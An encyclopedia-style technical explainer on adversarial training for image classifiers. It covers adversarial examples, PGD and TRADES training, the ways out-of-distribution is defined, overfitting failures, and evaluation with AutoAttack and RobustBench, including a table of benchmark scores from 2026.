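# Adversarial training and the robustness of predictions on out-of-distribution inputs

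## What adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs are

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker has deliberately altered to make it fail. Researchers developed it as a defence against such attacks. Many also expect it to make predictions more reliable on out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a source that differs in some stated respect from the source of the training data. For a classifier trained on clear daytime photographs, photographs taken at night or in fog are out-of-distribution. It is not obvious that training on tiny, deliberate alterations should help with fog. People also use "out-of-distribution" for several different things, so the expectation has to be split into separate claims before anyone can test it. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers.

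### Image classifiers, scores and confidence

An image classifier takes in the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks. As Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), the last layer of such a network produces one number per class, the score (or logit) of that class. A function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, z_C into positive numbers that add up to one:

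p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

The predicted class is the one with the largest p, and that largest p is the model's confidence. The softmax formula does not guarantee that this confidence equals the probability that the prediction is correct. Softmax also has no output for "none of these", and the values of p sum to one whatever the picture shows. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes.

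Most of the experiments use two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, has 60,000 colour images in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the classifier receives 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the standard version of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. They collected the images through search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one matched its label.

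In both datasets, the test images come from the same collection process as the training images. Clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images that the model classifies correctly, therefore usually measures performance on in-distribution data. A high score shows little beyond how well the model does on similar images.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

By 2004, well before deep networks became dominant, spammers were getting past linear spam filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a related weakness in image networks. They started from a correctly classified picture and searched for the smallest change to its pixel values that would produce a chosen wrong label. The search succeeded for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. They called the altered inputs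 adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, labelled a whole set of pictures "ostrich" after changes that averaged about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some adversarial examples also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on a separate half of the data, so a single unlucky training run could not explain the errors.

An adversarial example, then, is an input that someone has changed on purpose, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a number. Write r for the list of changes to the pixel values, one entry per value. Two ways of measuring its size dominate the literature:

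- The ℓ∞ norm, max |rᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value.
- The ℓ2 norm, √(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₙ²), is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change.

The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm that the attacker's perturbation may have. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this attacker may change every value by up to 8, about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker can change a few values a lot or all of them slightly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it means very little unless the norm and ε are reported with it.

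The budget is a rough proxy for whether a change preserves the picture's content, which is harder to define. For example, raising the brightness by a fifth of the range moves many pixel values by 51/255, more than six times the usual budget, but it wouldn't make a person mistake a cat for a dog.

### Why so little is enough

The mechanism can be seen in a linear classifier that labels a CIFAR-10 image "cat" when a weighted sum of its 3,072 pixel values is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. Changing a single pixel value from black to full brightness then shifts the sum by only 0.01.

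An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the score the same way, and the total is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights:

(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

Now replace the attacker with a coin. Each value goes up or down by the same 8/255, at random. Most of the pushes cancel, and the typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of values:

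(8/255) × √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017

The random change is exactly as large as the attack, value by value, and has about 55 times less effect. Say the picture starts with a lead of 0.5 for "cat", which softmax over the two classes turns into a confidence of 62%. After the coin flips it is still about 62%. After the attack the lead is −0.46, and the model outputs "dog" with 61% confidence. (The sums ignore values already so near black or white that they cannot move the full distance.)

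Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave this argument in general form. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by at most ε can move the score by up to ε·m·n. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many inputs there are, but its effect grows with n, and images have many inputs. They tested this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are close to pure black or white.

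Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same arithmetic to apply. The contrast between random and chosen changes also carries over, so a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still have no resistance to an attacker. In the MNIST experiments of Szegedy and colleagues, a small network with two hidden layers got every image wrong after adversarial changes with an average size of 0.065. Random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 4.3%. At noise of size 1, where a person can hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right.

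Checking a network's confidence is not a reliable way to catch these errors either. One network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### Four things people call out-of-distribution

"Out-of-distribution" most often means that the classes stay the same but the pictures look different, for example because of fog, blur or a new camera, or because they are sketches instead of photographs. The model should still output "cat" for a picture of a cat in fog.

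Another kind of distribution shift changes the link between a spurious feature and the label. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere, while a core feature determines the label wherever the data come from. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) uses the standard example, a dataset called Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell water birds from land birds. In the training pictures, the background mostly matches the kind of bird, so a classifier can score well by relying on the background and then fail on a land bird photographed over water. Land birds and water both appear in the training pictures, but how often they appear together has changed.

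Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, put numbers on the distinction. Let z stand for the features that do not determine the label, with distribution p in the training data and q in the test data. Let S contain the values of z that occur in only one of the two, and T the values that occur in both. Their two measures are

diversity shift = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

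and both run from 0 to 1. If no training picture has fog and every test picture does, diversity shift is 1 and correlation shift is 0. For the opposite case, take digits of two classes, half red and half green in both sets. In training, 90% of the red ones belong to the first class and 90% of the green ones to the second; at test time the colours swap. Diversity shift is then 0, since no colour is new, and correlation shift is 0.8. A dataset called Colored MNIST works on this principle.

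Real data often mix diversity shift and correlation shift. ImageNet-V2 is a later test set for the ImageNet classes, and a person can hardly tell it from the original, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them. They also compared ordinary training with 15 methods meant to improve performance on shifted data, using four datasets with mostly diversity shift and three with mostly correlation shift. Most of the methods beat ordinary training on at most one of the two groups. Adversarial training was not among the 15, but the result is a good reason to report performance on different shifts separately rather than as a single average. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) adopts the same division and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of the older term covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not.

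An unseen attack is one whose type or strength was not used in training, though the images themselves may be familiar. A model trained against ℓ∞ changes with a budget of 8/255 might face a larger budget, an ℓ2 attack, or an attack that shifts the colours or slightly warps the image. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this threat shift, counts it as a special type of distribution shift, and measures it separately from dataset shift, in which the images change and the attack stays the same. The separation seems right because an attacker, unlike a natural change such as fog, can target a particular model's weaknesses.

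Out-of-distribution inputs also include objects that belong to none of the classes a model was trained on. In CIFAR-10, for example, the "automobile" class covers sedans and SUVs, the "truck" class covers only big trucks, and Krizhevsky notes that neither includes pickup trucks. A picture of a pickup therefore has no correct label among the ten. The model should respond with low confidence or some other signal that lets the system set the picture aside. Distinguishing such inputs from ordinary ones is called OOD detection. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats new categories and changed appearance as two independent axes. A driving system that was never trained on bicycles needs to flag one as unknown. At night, the same system encounters familiar categories but may perform worse on them.

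The boundary between trained categories and everything else is easy to get wrong in practice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset of scanned documents, uses one test set of 1,002 documents that belong to the trained categories but come from a new source, and another of documents outside those categories. The audit found receipts in the trained category "budget" and business cards in "resume", although other studies had treated both as out-of-distribution for classifiers trained on this dataset. A model that recognised these documents as belonging to the trained categories was therefore correct.

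The literature does not distinguish consistently between the four. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists changed backgrounds, changed sensors and adversarial perturbations together as examples of covariate shift. According to the survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most work on detection uses "out-of-distribution" to mean outside the label set. Two papers can therefore both report better "OOD robustness" after measuring entirely different things.

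### The claim and how to test it

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, lists adversarial training among the methods for out-of-distribution generalisation. According to the survey, repeatedly training on the worst change within a small distance of each input gives a model "smoother and more stable decision boundaries" that react less when the input changes, so the model does better on unseen or shifted data. For language models, the survey cites FreeLB, an adversarial training method that improved generalisation in most of the scenarios tested. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) makes the same claim for recordings of birds.

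The first of the argument's two steps is reasonably well supported. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues review evidence that the decision boundaries of adversarially trained networks are farther from most data points and less sharply curved than those of networks with standard training. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared two network designs on CIFAR-10, each with and without adversarial training. The training method changed the distances to the boundary far more than the network design did.

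The second step goes from smoothness close to the training images to good behaviour on images that may lie nowhere near them. That is where the doubt sits, and "good behaviour" covers at least four separate measurements:

1. Accuracy on changed inputs: the share of shifted but unattacked images that the model gets right.
2. Resistance to attack on changed inputs: robust accuracy on those same shifted images.
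3. Resistance to unseen attacks: robust accuracy when the norm, the budget or the type of change differs from training.
4. Confidence on inputs the model should not recognise: whether it is lower than on ordinary inputs, by enough to tell them apart.

By definition, robust accuracy on a set of images can't exceed clean accuracy on the same set, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged. Beyond that, doing well on one of these measures guarantees very little about the others.

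A guarantee that a model's prediction holds for every change of up to 8/255 around every training image doesn't cover a foggy photograph, which lies far outside that range. A Waterbirds classifier that relies on the background could be hard to attack, since the background fills much of the picture and a tiny change may not disguise it, but it would still be wrong about the land bird over water. Wang and colleagues treat resistance to attack and performance on shifted data as different properties, which can trade off against each other. Conversely, a model may label foggy cats correctly but with a score like the one in the worked example, in which case an attacker can still make it mislabel them.

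Resistance to one attack need not carry over to another either. The earlier linear score has 3,072 weights of ±0.01; a second might have a weight of 10 on one pixel value and zero on the rest. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the worst change moves the first score by 0.96 and the second by 0.31. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it moves the first by 0.28 and the second by 5. If both start with the same lead on a picture, changing the single-weight model's prediction takes an ℓ∞ change about three times as large, but an ℓ2 change only one-eighteenth as large. Trained networks are less extreme, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that training against ℓ∞ changes may fail to improve resistance to other attacks, such as those that alter only a few pixels.

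Adversarial robustness has even less to do with a model's confidence on out-of-distribution inputs. A model that outputs "cat" with 99% confidence for every input is perfectly smooth, and no attacker can change its answer, but it is also 99% confident that a pickup truck is a cat.

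## How adversarial training works

Standard training adjusts a network's weights until the network does well on the training images as they are. Adversarial training adjusts them until the network does well on the worst version of each image that an attacker can make within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single optimisation problem, and most later work starts from it:

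min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- x is an image and y its correct label. They come from the data distribution D, and E is the average over that distribution. In practice it is an average over the training set.
- θ stands for all the weights of the network.
- δ is the perturbation (r in the previous section), and ε is the budget.
- L is the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. It is nearly always the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

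The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. With ε = 0, the formula reduces to standard training. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the attack cut the lead for "cat" from 0.5 to −0.46, raising the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. Adversarial training works to lower the 0.95 rather than the 0.47 used in standard training.

### One training step

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on a search called projected gradient descent, or PGD. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) The search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which indicates how the loss would respond to a small change in each one. The algorithm that computes gradients for the weights in ordinary training, backpropagation, provides this one too. For an ℓ∞ budget, a training step goes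 like this:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the altered image and move every value by a fixed amount α in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Where a value has moved more than ε from the original, set it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the move and the projection, N times in all.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the final altered image, with the original label, and change the weights so that the loss falls.

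In pseudocode, with η for the learning rate (the size of a weight update) and an epoch meaning one pass through the training set:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat N times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
        θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
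```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven moves of size 2. Seven moves can cover a distance of 14, which is nearly the full width of 16 from one edge of the budget to the other. The algorithm makes new adversarial examples in every epoch, because those that caused errors with the old weights may not cause errors with the new ones.

The weight update treats δ as fixed, although a real attacker would choose a different δ once the weights had changed. Danskin's theorem justifies this: if the loss is smooth and δ is a true maximiser, the gradient computed at δ still gives a direction that lowers the inner maximum. Neither condition quite holds in practice, because real networks have kinks and training finds only an approximate maximiser. The adversarial loss still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues, but they found that the network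 has to be large enough. Small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting the same class for every image, even when standard training made the same network accurate.

The search slows training. Each batch requires N gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights, so seven-step training needs eight where standard training needs one. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, ran the original CIFAR-10 training code on their own hardware, which took almost 83 hours. With a better learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, they trained a seven-step model to 45% robust accuracy in about 17 minutes, though both changes also speed up standard training. A variant called "free" adversarial training computes the gradients for the pixels and the weights in the same backward pass. It repeats each batch several times and cuts the number of epochs to match.

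### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an explicit formula that shows what adversarial training penalises. Let y be +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and let the score be w·x + b. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is correct, and the logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) is log(1 + e^(−m)).

A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ). Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can choose each δᵢ separately. The most damaging choice is δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ), which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding these up gives

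worst-case margin = m − ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = m − ε‖w‖₁

and since the loss only rises as the margin falls,

max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} loss = log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖w‖₁)).

The margin shrinks by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. The earlier classifier had 3,072 weights of ±0.01, so its ℓ1 norm is 30.72, and an ε of 8/255 reduces every margin by 0.96.

Increasing |wᵢ| slightly therefore changes the worst-case margin at a rate of y·xᵢ·sign(wᵢ) − ε. Because the −ε term applies to every weight, a nonzero weight on a pixel value is useful only if the average of y·xᵢ·sign(wᵢ) over the training images, with the badly fitted ones counting most, exceeds ε. Standard training can combine thousands of pixel values that are each weakly correlated with the label, but adversarial training drives the weights on most of them to zero.

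This resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. But here the norm is inside the logarithm, so its effect can fade once the model is confident, as Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out. At a margin of 0.5, the 0.96 penalty doubles the loss from 0.47 to 0.95. At a margin of 10, it raises the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.0001, which hardly matters. How soon the penalty fades depends on the budget ε. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) reports that with ε around 0.25, logistic regression spends much of its training time in the range where the loss is close to linear, and there the penalty acts as if it were added to the loss.

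With an ℓ2 budget, the same derivation gives m − ε‖w‖₂. Unlike training against ℓ∞ perturbations, training against ℓ2 perturbations therefore does not discourage spreading the weights over many pixel values.

Training with random noise instead of adversarial examples gives little protection against attacks, because the noise mostly cancels out and so has little effect on the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits with noise of ±0.25 on every pixel, and the networks still had an error rate of 86.2% under a one-step attack of the same size. A somewhat larger network trained on adversarial examples had an error rate of 17.9%.

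### What a low loss guarantees

If the cross-entropy stays below log 2, about 0.69, at every point within the budget around an image, the correct label has more than half of the probability at each of those points. No attack within the budget, even one not yet invented, can then change the prediction. The training objective is designed to provide this guarantee.

But PGD finds a high loss that may not be the maximum, so withstanding it is evidence of resistance but not proof. Mądry and colleagues tested the search by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at points far apart, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that attackers who use only gradients will not find points with much higher losses, though they granted that isolated ones might exist.

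For small networks, an exact solver can measure the gap between accuracy under attack and true robust accuracy. Wong and colleagues used one on a small network trained with PGD on MNIST. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, the network resisted a PGD attack on 97.66% of test images, but the solver proved only 96.7% safe, so PGD had missed an error on roughly one image in a hundred. The computation was too large at a budget of 0.3 and for networks trained on any bigger dataset. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet therefore nearly always means accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

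The guarantee also covers only images around which the loss is low. Training lowers the loss around the training images, but getting this to generalise to test images is a serious problem. Any improvement on images well outside the perturbation budget is a side effect, because the training objective does not include the loss there.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

In the objective above, the network sees only attacked images. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed a method called TRADES that handles correctness and stability separately. They start from an identity. An attacker succeeds on an image either because the model gets it wrong already or because the model gets it right but the decision boundary lies within ε. Robust error is therefore clean error plus the share of images that are correct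 but too close to the boundary. TRADES has a term for each part:

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for the image, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k/q_k). It measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. For the cat picture, the attack changes the probabilities from 62% and 38% to 39% and 61%, a divergence of 0.11. With β = 6, a common setting, the penalty is 0.68, which is added to a clean loss of 0.47.

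The penalty does not use the correct label, so it would be zero for a network that gave every image the same probabilities. Only the clean loss prevents training from producing such a network. β sets the balance between the clean loss and the penalty. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by about four points and robust accuracy rose by more than seven. TRADES starts the inner search from a slightly noisy copy of the image because the divergence is at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero.

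*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely these methods are related by writing the training loss as the clean loss plus β times the difference between the attacked loss and the clean loss. Standard training has β = 0, and the method of Mądry and colleagues has β = 1. Setting β = ½ gives the even mixture of clean and attacked images that Goodfellow and colleagues used in 2014. Replacing the difference with the KL divergence gives TRADES.

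### When the training attack is too weak

The obvious way to save time is to attack with a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues computes one gradient at the original image and moves every pixel value by the full ε. This produces the worst case for a linear model, but for a deep network it is an approximation that can fail badly when ε is large, because the loss may not be close to linear over that distance. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to them and had no resistance to PGD.

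Wong and colleagues showed that one-step training can work if the attack starts from a random point and takes a step of 1.25ε. An epoch then takes about as much computation as two standard epochs, and on CIFAR-10 the resulting model had 46% robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack. But with a step of 2ε, or with no random start, robust accuracy was 0.00% while clean accuracy stayed at 85% or more, so measuring clean accuracy alone would not reveal the failure. They called this catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to PGD suddenly collapses at some point in training, even on the training images.

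Researchers disagree about why the random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it exposes the network to a wider range of perturbations. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues instead that the random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and that the linear guess is more accurate over a shorter distance. It also found that the random start stops working at larger budgets. In the CIFAR-10 runs of *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Researchers have since proposed many fixes, but *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) says that they do not adequately explain the mechanism.

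A multi-step search doesn't give complete protection either. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained the same network on CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with identical settings but different random seeds. One run had 24% robust accuracy under PGD and 20% under AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks. Another had 29% under PGD and 10% under AutoAttack. Most of the extra drop in accuracy came from the one attack in the set that uses no gradients. In the second run, the loss surface had become so rugged that gradients no longer led an attacker to the adversarial examples, even though they still existed. This is known as gradient masking. How often it occurred depended heavily on β. With the study's default batch size and learning rate, it affected all ten runs at β = 1, seven of ten at β = 3 and none at β =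 6.

These failures all occur because training lowers the loss at the points the search finds, and a network can achieve that either by resisting attack or by making the search fail. We can't tell which happened from robust accuracy measured with the attack used in training.

### Robust overfitting and the need for data

Even when the training attack works well, adversarially trained networks overfit, whereas standard networks can usually fit the training set perfectly without getting worse on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked the error on attacked test images. The error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. On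 ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, the error rose from a low of 62.7% to 85.5%. Networks trained with TRADES also overfit.

This robust overfitting develops gradually and appears on unseen images, whereas catastrophic overfitting is sudden and appears on the training images too. The simplest remedy is to stop training early or keep the weights from the best epoch. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping made plain PGD training perform as well as TRADES, so much of the apparent progress from newer algorithms had come from stopping at a good time. They also tried weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these alone clearly beat early stopping. Adding unlabelled images was a partial exception, since it produced better models at some epochs, although results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

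Extra images probably help because each one trains the network on a whole region of perturbed versions. A large network can fit the regions around 50,000 training images and still make errors in the regions around new ones, and more images cover more of the space where test images fall. The TRADES penalty can use unlabeled images, as Zhang and colleagues noted. The clean loss needs labels, so *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a model with standard training to label the extra images before adversarial training starts. Images from a generative model can also help if they resemble real ones and most of their labels are right. Real or generated, extra images help most when they come from roughly the same distribution as the test images, so a gain from them does not by itself show that the model performs better on a different distribution.

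### Variants that aim at ordinary accuracy

Some methods use adversarial examples for purposes other than defence. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which treats them as extra training data for a model that will be used on unattacked images. Its main change is to batch normalisation, a common type of layer that rescales the network's internal values using their mean and variance over the current batch. At test time, the layer uses averages of these statistics collected during training. Attacked images produce different statistics from clean ones, so a network trained on a mixture ends up with averages that suit neither.

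AdvProp gives the network two sets of normalisation layers, a main set for clean images and an auxiliary set for attacked ones, and shares all other weights between them. The attack is computed through the auxiliary set, and each weight update lowers the sum of the losses on the clean and attacked images. At test time the auxiliary layers are removed, so the network normalises every image as if it were clean. For EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, Xie and colleagues reported a gain of 0.7 points on ordinary ImageNet images and larger gains on several changed versions of the dataset. The method takes a lot of compute because every batch needs the attack and then a pass over both versions. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that simply cutting the number of epochs to compensate removed much of the benefit.

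Discrete adversarial training changes how adversarial images are generated. *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) passes each image through VQGAN, a model that divides a picture into a grid and replaces each cell's description with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The attacker looks for changes that alter which entries the image receives, a decoder turns the resulting entries back into a picture, and the classifier trains on that picture. The result looks more like an image with some local details swapped than like fine-grained pixel noise, and it is not constrained to stay within 8/255 of the original.

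These variants are also called adversarial training and use mostly the same method, but they can produce very different models. In *EasyRobust*, a software toolkit for training and testing such models, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) classify ordinary adversarial training as a defence against attacks, AdvProp as a method for out-of-distribution images, and discrete adversarial training as both. In their ImageNet runs with the ResNet-50 network design, accuracy on unchanged images was 65.1% with ordinary adversarial training and 76.6% with AdvProp. Because the two models differ this much, a gain from AdvProp on changed images can't be credited to ordinary adversarial training.

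## What adversarial training gains and costs on familiar data

The best adversarially trained model on the main public leaderboard for CIFAR-10 classifies about 74% of test images correctly under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, while a model with standard training gets none right. However, adversarially trained models lose an average of 4 to 14 percentage points of clean accuracy, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. Both figures are easy to get wrong, because researchers have often overstated robust accuracy by using weak attacks, and papers on robust models rarely report the clean accuracy of the same network with standard training.

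### Why weak attacks overstate robustness

An attack can miss adversarial examples, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*. Certified methods, which prove that some images have no adversarial examples, give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value.

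Testing with a weak attack can greatly overestimate a model's robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on fast adversarial training, reports that one CIFAR-10 model had 51.31% robust accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack but 42.43% under AutoAttack, at the same budget of 8/255. PGD missed adversarial examples for about nine in every hundred test images.

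Gradient masking, described in the previous section, is a common cause. Multiplying both scores of the earlier cat-and-dog classifier by 1,000 is enough to produce it. Every prediction stays the same, so every adversarial example still works. But the lead of 0.5 for "cat" becomes 500, and softmax gives "dog" a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient of the cross-entropy exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the model would look almost perfectly robust.

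Some defences have the same effect in less obvious ways. Rounding the pixel values to a few levels makes the network's output change in steps, so it is flat nearly everywhere. Random operations in the network make its gradients noisy, and solving an optimisation problem before each prediction means the gradients take much more computation. The adversarial examples usually remain, and a better search can find them.

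### AutoAttack and attacks adapted to a defence

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, is the usual remedy, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that survived the ones before:

1. A version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the cross-entropy.
2. The same search with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes. This loss divides the correct class's lead by another gap between scores, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 changes nothing.
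3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so nobody can weaken the test by choosing a bad step size. In their software documentation, Croce and colleagues run part of the suite on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An adversarially trained model classifies 46 of them correctly before any attack. A simple PGD attack leaves 29 correct. The first AutoAttack search leaves 27, and a search with the second loss reduces that to 26.

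*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, found that nearly all models without adversarial training fell below 10% accuracy under the full AutoAttack suite. Its main tests used weaker attacks because these accuracies were too low to compare the models. AutoAttack's estimates for adversarially trained models have some independent support. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that BETA, an attack built on a different objective, matched them without restarts or adaptive step sizes.

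Still, AutoAttack is a fixed set of four searches, and a new defence can defeat them all without being robust. Researchers check for this with an adaptive attack, which is designed against one particular defence. If a defence rounds its inputs, for example, the attacker can run the network unchanged to get the prediction, then replace the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the evaluation checklist of Carlini and colleagues (2019), which includes using adaptive attacks, using varied attacks and verifying that each attack has converged.

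### RobustBench and the current scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that combines the two approaches. Its organisers run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, at a fixed budget per dataset. They accept only models that have usable gradients, give the same output every time and do not run an optimisation loop to make a prediction. These rules exclude some defences that might work. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a shorter list with reliable scores. The software also flags results that look doubtful. Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the leaderboard then shows the lowest score as the "best known" robust accuracy.

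MeanSparse, a 2024 method, adds a step to a trained network that removes small variations of its internal values around their averages. Adaptive attacks eliminated the apparent robustness gains of three MeanSparse models. The first, a version of WideResNet-94-16 (a convolutional network with 94 layers, 16 times wider than the basic design), has 93.60% clean accuracy and reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first on the CIFAR-10 list. According to RobustBench, an adaptive attack with BPDA cut this to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the adversarially trained network without the extra step. The second model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% for its underlying network. The third, on CIFAR-100, fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% for its underlying network.

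Other corrections were larger. A defence based on differential equations dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators reused adversarial examples made against the plain network it was built on. Another defence, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when evaluators ran one restart of the first AutoAttack search and 30 restarts of Square Attack.

These were the main scores in spring 2026, using the best known robust accuracy:

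| Dataset and budget | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10, standard training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16, leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16, leader | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16, leader | 75.22% | 42.66% |
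| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50, standard training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ResNet-50, adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
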